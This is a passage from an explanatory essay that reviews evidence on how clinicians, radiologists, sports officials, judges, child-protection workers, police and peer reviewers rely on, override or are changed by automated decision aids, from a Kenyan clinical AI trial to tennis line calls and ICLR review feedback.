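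Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes and reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The notes were also more complete with the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

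The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, and the officers were unevenly spread. At one clinic, 24 patients saw an officer without the AI and 329 saw one with it. At another, 585 saw an officer without the AI and 90 saw one with it. If officers with the AI saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, their raw failure rate could be higher even if the AI helped at every clinic.

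| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

In this example, the AI prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is slightly higher with the AI because most of the patients in that group attended clinic A. The trial's adjusted analysis accounted for such differences between clinics and between officers, so it gives a better estimate of the AI's effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

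The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In the earlier study, the AI prevented 13% of treatment errors. Even if such errors caused every treatment failure, and all were equally harmful, preventing 13% of them would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*).

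The comparison group may have benefited from the AI too. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult a few weeks before. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink. An officer in the earlier study said that colleagues without the AI were also writing better notes.

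### Officers who did not follow good alerts

The family physicians also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the AI's output as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%. They rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these responses to be unjustified.

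This is evidence of under-reliance. The physicians rated only 82 of the 1,000 outputs neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice they considered good. The officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they followed some of it, which is a less obvious failure than ignoring an alert.

The physicians may have judged the officers too harshly, because they were reviewing records afterwards, whereas an officer may see up to six patients an hour. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being worth acting on. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to NPR, finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the others are seldom wrong. She described a yellow alert that prompted her to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and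 said she would otherwise have diagnosed a cold and sent the child home.

This review covered only red alerts, so it has no data on how officers behaved when the AI wrongly showed a green tick, which is where omission errors would occur.

### An alert when a radiologist calls a suspicious scan normal

Breast screening programmes provide better evidence about missed problems, because a cancer that everyone overlooks often becomes apparent later. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either saw something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

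The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist before anyone had read them, so the tags were advice-first. It also had a decide-first, passive "safety net" for the 1.5% or so that it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help, and an alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if the radiologist called the examination normal.

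| Safety net in the AI group of 260,739 women | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. The false alarms led to further tests for 337 women without cancer. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them.

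Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, just over half of those they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of the women concerned had cancer, so Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow them for two to three years. If few did, the radiologists spared the others unnecessary tests, but if many did, they relied too little on the AI.

Overall, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). These figures are adjusted, which matters even more here than in Kenya because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers discovered this habit during the study and changed their analysis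 to correct for it. They found no sign of remaining bias, but an observational study cannot rule it out.

The "normal" tags could produce omission errors if radiologists took less care over tagged examinations. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on examinations with no tag or alert. The shorter reading time might be sensible, since the tagged examinations were probably easier.

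| Examinations that the AI rated normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found proportionally fewer cancers in these examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer. This would be expected if the tags made them less vigilant, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The recall rates do not fit that explanation, because radiologists who trusted the tags should have recalled fewer of these women. The groups may also have differed from the start, and some radiologists had seen the tag before switching to other software.

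### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids self-selection because researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, so the AI replaced many second readings.

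*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed, and some that were not yet visible.

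There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, but it did not show an improvement. Some accounts present the reduction as established. For example, RACGP, the news service of Australia's college of general practitioners, reported that women screened with AI were 12% less likely to be diagnosed with breast cancer in the following years.

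Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher with the AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Most of this gain came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. That concern is greatest for cancers confined to the milk ducts, but sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers. Specificity, the share of women without cancer that screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

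The interval cancer rate is the most reassuring evidence so far about omission errors, because it should have risen if radiologists had relied on the AI so heavily that they missed many more cancers. The trial measures only the overall result, so it cannot rule out that radiologists missed some cancers because of the AI and found others thanks to it. It also cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks on a radiologist's judgement from the effect of removing a second reader.

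*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Any examination that the AI rated above a set risk went to a group discussion, even if no radiologist had selected it. The AI therefore could not influence the first readings, but it could still influence the discussion.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

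Hospitals have used automated prescription warnings for much longer, and most of these follow fixed rules. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another, the software displays an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of such alerts. One explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss all of them.

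An override rate alone does not show whether doctors are making mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are important. A doctor who overrides 90 may have read all 100 and correctly accepted the 10 important ones. Another doctor who overrides 90 without reading any would, on average, dismiss 9 of the 10 important ones, putting patients at risk.

Doctors who override an alert may not be rejecting its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92% of them. In 33% of the overrides they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they followed the warning in some way in more than half of the overrides. But they may have picked a reason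 from the menu only to close the alert quickly.

Doctors override other alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied software warnings about painkillers that certain patients break down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care but 57% in rheumatology, and 60% for patients who had received such a painkiller before but 4% for the others. Clinicians were apparently judging the individual patient, since someone who has taken a drug without trouble gives less cause for concern. However, past use does not make the drug safe, because harm can build up over time.

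Researchers can use the same kind of information to identify bad alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a search of hospital records for patients who had already received the drug that triggered an allergy warning. If a patient had tolerated the drug, the warning was probably false and the override was right. Hospitals could then remove such alerts, which might make doctors more willing to read the rest. Penda also adopted a more lenient standard during testing, when AI Consult produced so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that officers might have learned to ignore them.

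### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor who works with an AI for months may become worse at doing the task without it. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about operators who only watch a machine.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and doctors then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

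Before the centres introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

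Critics have suggested other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Another expert, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear why some patients were still examined without the software after its introduction. If doctors used it more for patients likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer.

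Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that the doctors' unaided performance fell but interpret the decline differently. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and focus more on other parts of their work. They consider this harmful only if a hospital does not preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or gives misleading results. They recommend regular practice with the AI turned off and separate records of performance with and without it.

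The distinction is useful, because a doctor working without AI has no output to rely on. But the study did not show that the doctors had improved at anything else, so reallocation is only one possible explanation. In a reply to the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating". They also suggest that a loss of skill could distort randomised trials. If the same doctors work with and without AI, and using AI makes them worse when they work without it, the trial will exaggerate AI's benefit.

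A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
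| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before, and the confidence intervals exclude a relative fall as large as the one estimated in Poland. However, the two studies counted different growths, and the inexperienced doctors gained practice over the many months of the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

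Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Such a loss would still matter in a hospital that uses AI every day, because doctors there need their unaided skill whenever the software misses something.

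### Why automation bias is hard to see in routine data

Routine records usually contain only the final decision, so if a clinical officer keeps a wrong diagnosis after the AI gives it a green tick, the records cannot show whether the tick made a difference. A randomised trial can show how much the AI changed the total number of errors, but that total does not separate the errors it prevented from those it caused. An AI that prevents three errors and causes one has the same total effect as an AI that prevents two and causes none.

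Officers in the Kenyan trial may have made omission errors when using the AI, but the trial's data cannot confirm this. Officers with the AI classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had identified some patients as already having diabetes, which moved them out of the at-risk group. But the officers may also have looked less carefully for risk factors because they expected the AI to flag them. The difference could also be due to chance, since the trial compared many outcomes.

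Patients' reports can be misleading as well. In the 2025 study at Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. A hospital that judged its AI by whether patients came back or went elsewhere could therefore mistake some errors for good care.

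Penda's software can already hide the AI's results, so its clinics could run the comparison that the experiments with planted errors lacked. They could hide the green tick in randomly chosen visits and count how often officers corrected a wrong diagnosis with and without the tick. Every yellow and red alert would still appear, so no patient would lose the benefit of a warning.

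## Deployed systems in sport, courts, child protection and peer review

Professional tennis has better records than most clinics because cameras measure where each ball lands and researchers can work out what officials called before any check.

From 2006, players at many tennis tournaments could challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, which uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct the ball's path, then showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the officials' call. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the officials had been right. The officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they could not copy it. But they knew a challenge might expose their mistake to the whole stadium, and this could change how they called.

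### Line calls in tennis

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed but players could not yet challenge calls. The recordings do not include the calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out but won the point, the officials must have called it in. The researchers took the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned from records of challenges.

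Officials called 43% of balls landing within 20 mm of either side of the line "in" when players could not challenge calls for review, and 49% when they could. As a result, they wrongly called balls "in" more often and wrongly called balls "out" less often. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if review had no effect.

| Where the ball landed | Mistaken call | Change with review | p-value |
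|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | "In" | +8.6 points | 0.052 |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | "Out" | −4.1 points | 0.256 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | "Out" | −7.7 points | 0.028 |

The 4.1-point fall could easily be due to chance. The evidence for an overall shift is stronger, because the change just outside the line was 14.5 points higher than the average change in the two bands inside it (p = 0.034). When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

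Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a successful challenge. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, Hawk-Eye's verdict decides the point. If they wrongly call a ball out, play stops, and nobody can restart the rally from the same position. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball and then award the point or order a replay, which may start another argument. An unsure official can avoid that argument by calling the ball in.

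Changes within matches fit this explanation. Officials called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. The response to an overturned "out" call was 8.9 points larger. Simply wanting to avoid being overturned would not explain the shift, because challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

Officials may also have learned from the screen. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, they made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 before review was introduced, and about 6 of each afterwards. One would expect this change if they had discovered that they were calling too many balls out. The study cannot separate learning from the wish to avoid disputes, but it is better evidence of changed incentives than of over-trust, because the officials received no advice when making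 their calls.

Officials showed little sign of becoming careless because Hawk-Eye could correct them. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (95% confidence interval from roughly 2.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher). Earlier versions of the study presented this as a general improvement, and Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that overall mistakes had fallen by 8%. In the 2026 version, the estimated reduction is still about 8% of the original error rate, but it is not statistically significant.

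Serves landing within 20 mm of the line were an exception, with officials' error rate rising by 7.3 percentage points from 32%. Officials may already have been watching serves as closely as they could, in which case review would have changed which call they favored without making them more attentive.

Doctors might respond differently to an AI that corrects them in private, since the tennis officials were corrected in front of an audience. Hawk-Eye is also unusually accurate, with an average error of 3.6 mm, although the electronic line-calling system at Wimbledon failed during a match in 2025. People may worry less about being overruled if they can plausibly blame the machine.

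### What review is worth once people respond to it

An organisation that wants to know what a check is worth might apply it to the mistakes people make now. Almog and colleagues show how this can go wrong if the check changes those mistakes. For each type of mistake, let E0 be the share of calls that are initially wrong without review and E1 the share with review. Review corrects a fraction η of the mistakes. Each mistake left in place costs w, and each corrected one still costs k, because a correction may require a replay or cause a dispute. Adding up over both types of mistake gives two values for the check:

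Value if officials do not change = sum of η·E0·(w − k)

Value once officials respond = sum of {E0·w − E1·[(1 − η)·w + η·k]}

The tennis records supply the shares.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Initial mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes left in place | 4.10 | 4.92 |

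If both mistakes cost the same and corrections cost nothing, the predicted reduction is 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls in the first calculation and 4.9 in the second. The larger reduction would justify spending about 32% more on the system. To justify a charge of $50,000 per court per week, with 625 close calls, an organiser would have to value each avoided mistake at $2,174 in the first calculation and $1,645 in the second.

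The system raises the total cost of mistakes if a mistaken "in" call costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken "out" call, because officials make more mistaken "in" calls when the system is used. An organiser who put the two costs at $4,000 and $400 would buy the system if they counted all mistakes equally, but reject it if they weighted mistakes by cost.

The 32% figure is uncertain because it relies on the raw fall in initial mistakes, which was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between matches. But the general point does not depend on that figure. If doctors find it more awkward to have an AI dispute a discharge than a scan, they may order more scans before the AI has checked anything. A hospital that tested the AI only on old records would not detect these extra scans.

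### Ball and strike calls in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026, having experimented with automated calls since 2019. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for an automated review. Each team has two challenges and loses one whenever the review upholds the umpire's call (*Challenge or Pass?*, 2026). *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, players, managers and fans strongly preferred challenges to full automation. Among fans, 47% favoured challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation.

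Because challenges are limited, a player has to judge both whether the umpire is wrong and whether a more important mistake might come later. *Challenge or Pass?* contrasts two first-inning calls, each with two outs and both challenges left. Starling Marte of the Royals did not challenge a third strike that public tracking data place outside the zone, and the inning ended with two runners on base. Nathaniel Lowe of the Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty. The system could have corrected both calls, but it was used only for the less important one. In the tennis matches, nearly three-quarters of the mistakes within 100 mm of the line stood because nobody challenged them. A check that runs only on request can therefore leave most errors in place even when it is almost never wrong.

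Early evidence suggests that baseball umpires also respond to the possibility of a challenge. According to Almog and colleagues, *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires briefly adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone after a reversal. They also cite *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), in which Michopoulos and colleagues found that umpires' calls can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven. In both cases, umpires may be responding to changed incentives, but they could also be learning where the automated zone ends.

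Automation may also erode skill. Almog and colleagues cite Cho's 2024 working paper, *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills*, which studies how baseball umpires' skills depreciate after automated assistance. This risk is probably smaller with challenges than with full automation, because umpires whose calls can be challenged still have to judge every pitch. Umpires who only relay a machine's calls don't get that practice, like Bainbridge's operators who only watched.

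### Bail recommendations

Judges can reject an algorithm's recommendation, unlike a Hawk-Eye ruling, which is final. In Kentucky, a court officer describes each new case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. An algorithm was already rating each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants rated low or moderate. The ratings were still calculated the same way.

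In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. In data on about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some of this increase could have come from the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

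Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of misdemeanours who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so the rating would have given them little new information.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave lenient judges cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the state recommended it. In Albright's model, a judge requires money if

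P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct to the judge > P(detention if money is required) × cost of detention to the judge

Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance that a defendant will commit misconduct if released, which would do 10 units of harm to her reputation, and a 50% chance that requiring money bail would keep the defendant in jail, which she counts as 3 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so she requires bail. If the recommendation reduces the harm from misconduct to 6, the expected harm of release falls to 1.2, and she releases the defendant even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

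Judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. They may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's comparison makes it unlikely that new information explains the whole effect, but it cannot separate these two motives from fear of blame. None of the three requires a judge to trust the algorithm more. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes people who comply to protect themselves, so a judge who follows the recommendation to avoid blame does not count as showing it and is instead responding to changed incentives.

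Elections can change judges' incentives too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates did not change much, so there is little sign that following the algorithm more closely improved the judges' decisions.

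Judges can also rely on an algorithm too little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. This is evidence of under-reliance, at least if the aim is to predict misconduct. Protecting judges from blame for following the algorithm might reduce the number of overrides, but it would not help them recognise which recommendations are wrong.

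### Child-protection workers and wrong risk scores

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

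A software fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which created something close to a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports. The tool had influenced which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

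Workers often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound, because more than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second. When a family should have had the mandatory label, workers were also about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was far too low as if it was correct. These results show little sign of omission errors caused by the tool.

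Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they were more likely to reject a mistaken label than a correct one. Nobody knows, however, how many of the 57% they would have investigated without the label. Below the highest scores, workers showed little sign of correcting for overestimates. They may therefore have made some commission errors, though the need for a supervisor's approval gave them a reason to comply even when they doubted the score.

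Workers could resist the faulty scores without noticing the fault, because they had heard the call and could open the family's records, which let them judge the case without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might check the records less. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and even a correct score is only a prediction of harm.

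### A trial of risk scores

A randomised trial in Colorado tested whether a similar score protects children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and could see scores only for randomly selected families. Each team heard the full report before it could look up the score, which estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The team then discussed the case and reached a unanimous decision. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

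Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. They did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often, but the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score.

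The score summarised the family's history but took no account of the new report. Grimon and Mills suggest that it could improve decisions without workers following it, by sparing them some of the effort of piecing that history together and leaving them more attention for what had changed. In their notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

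If this explanation is right, the trial shows neither over-trust nor harmful under-reliance. The workers used the score alongside information it lacked, like the radiologists who became more accurate when they saw patients' clinical histories. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

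The evidence that children were safer is promising but not conclusive. The fall in injury admissions could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell significantly (p = 0.046), but the researchers had specified its components before the trial and not the index itself. All six components fell, though none of the falls was significant at the 5% level.

The score may also have corrected a bias among workers. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

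### How often Spanish police change a risk rating

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence is likely to suffer more of it. An officer enters answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a rating that helps determine how much protection the woman receives. Officers can change the rating if the evidence warrants it, but according to a widely repeated figure, they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases.

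Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes that figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes it to the Eticas audit and argues that the ratings have become binding in practice. In a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials also gave a figure of about 95%, but they may have been repeating the earlier result.

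As with drug alerts, the rate alone does not show whether people are making mistakes. A better reason for concern, given in the investigation, is that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had a rating of negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of such killings since 2007, most of which the review did not cover.

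The ratings still contain useful information. In late 2024, about 85% of women with active cases were rated at little risk. If the share was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were about four times as likely to be killed as the others, even though they received more protection. It was therefore not unreasonable for an officer to usually accept the rating.

To show over-trust, researchers would need cases in which an officer had evidence of greater danger but kept a low rating. Even then, the officer might have had a reason other than trust. Raising a rating commits the police to more protection, and Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less when their workload increases. Some officers may also answer a doubtful question in a way that raises the rating, and the records would then show that they left the system's result unchanged. The 95% figure could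 reflect over-trust, changed incentives or justified agreement.

In January 2025, Spain announced VioGén 2, an updated version that requires more information about the victim and can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). Removing that rating could help whatever the reason for the 95%, because officers have less excuse to stop looking for danger when even the lowest rating indicates some risk.

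### AI feedback on finished peer reviews

The risk scores reach workers before they decide, whereas the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tested AI feedback on reviews that people had already written. Researchers who submit papers to the conference often complain that the reviews they receive from other researchers are vague. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference to receive comments from an AI system.

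The system read the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted any suggestions, visible only to that reviewer and the conference's programme chairs. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which had no part in acceptance decisions.

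Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the AI, since the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. But even if reviewers revised none of those, the revision rate among all selected reviews would be 22%, so the feedback clearly prompted revisions.

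It is less clear whether the revisions improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so they do not represent all revised reviews. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favour longer reviews. A comparison with revised reviews from the control group would have shown how much of the preference was due to the AI.

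Some reviewers adopted the AI's suggestions almost unchanged. One had criticised a paper for testing its method on too few visual tasks. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added them word for word. The review became more specific, but this does not show that the reviewer had thought further about the paper.

The effects on later discussion were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the review had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' responses to those replies were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

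Reviewers adopted only about 18% of all suggestions, based on an AI model's comparison of the original and revised reviews. This could be under-reliance, but nobody assessed whether the rejected suggestions were worth following. Reviewers also had little to gain from rewriting a finished review, which may have kept adoption low, although some may have made changes because the programme chairs could see the feedback.

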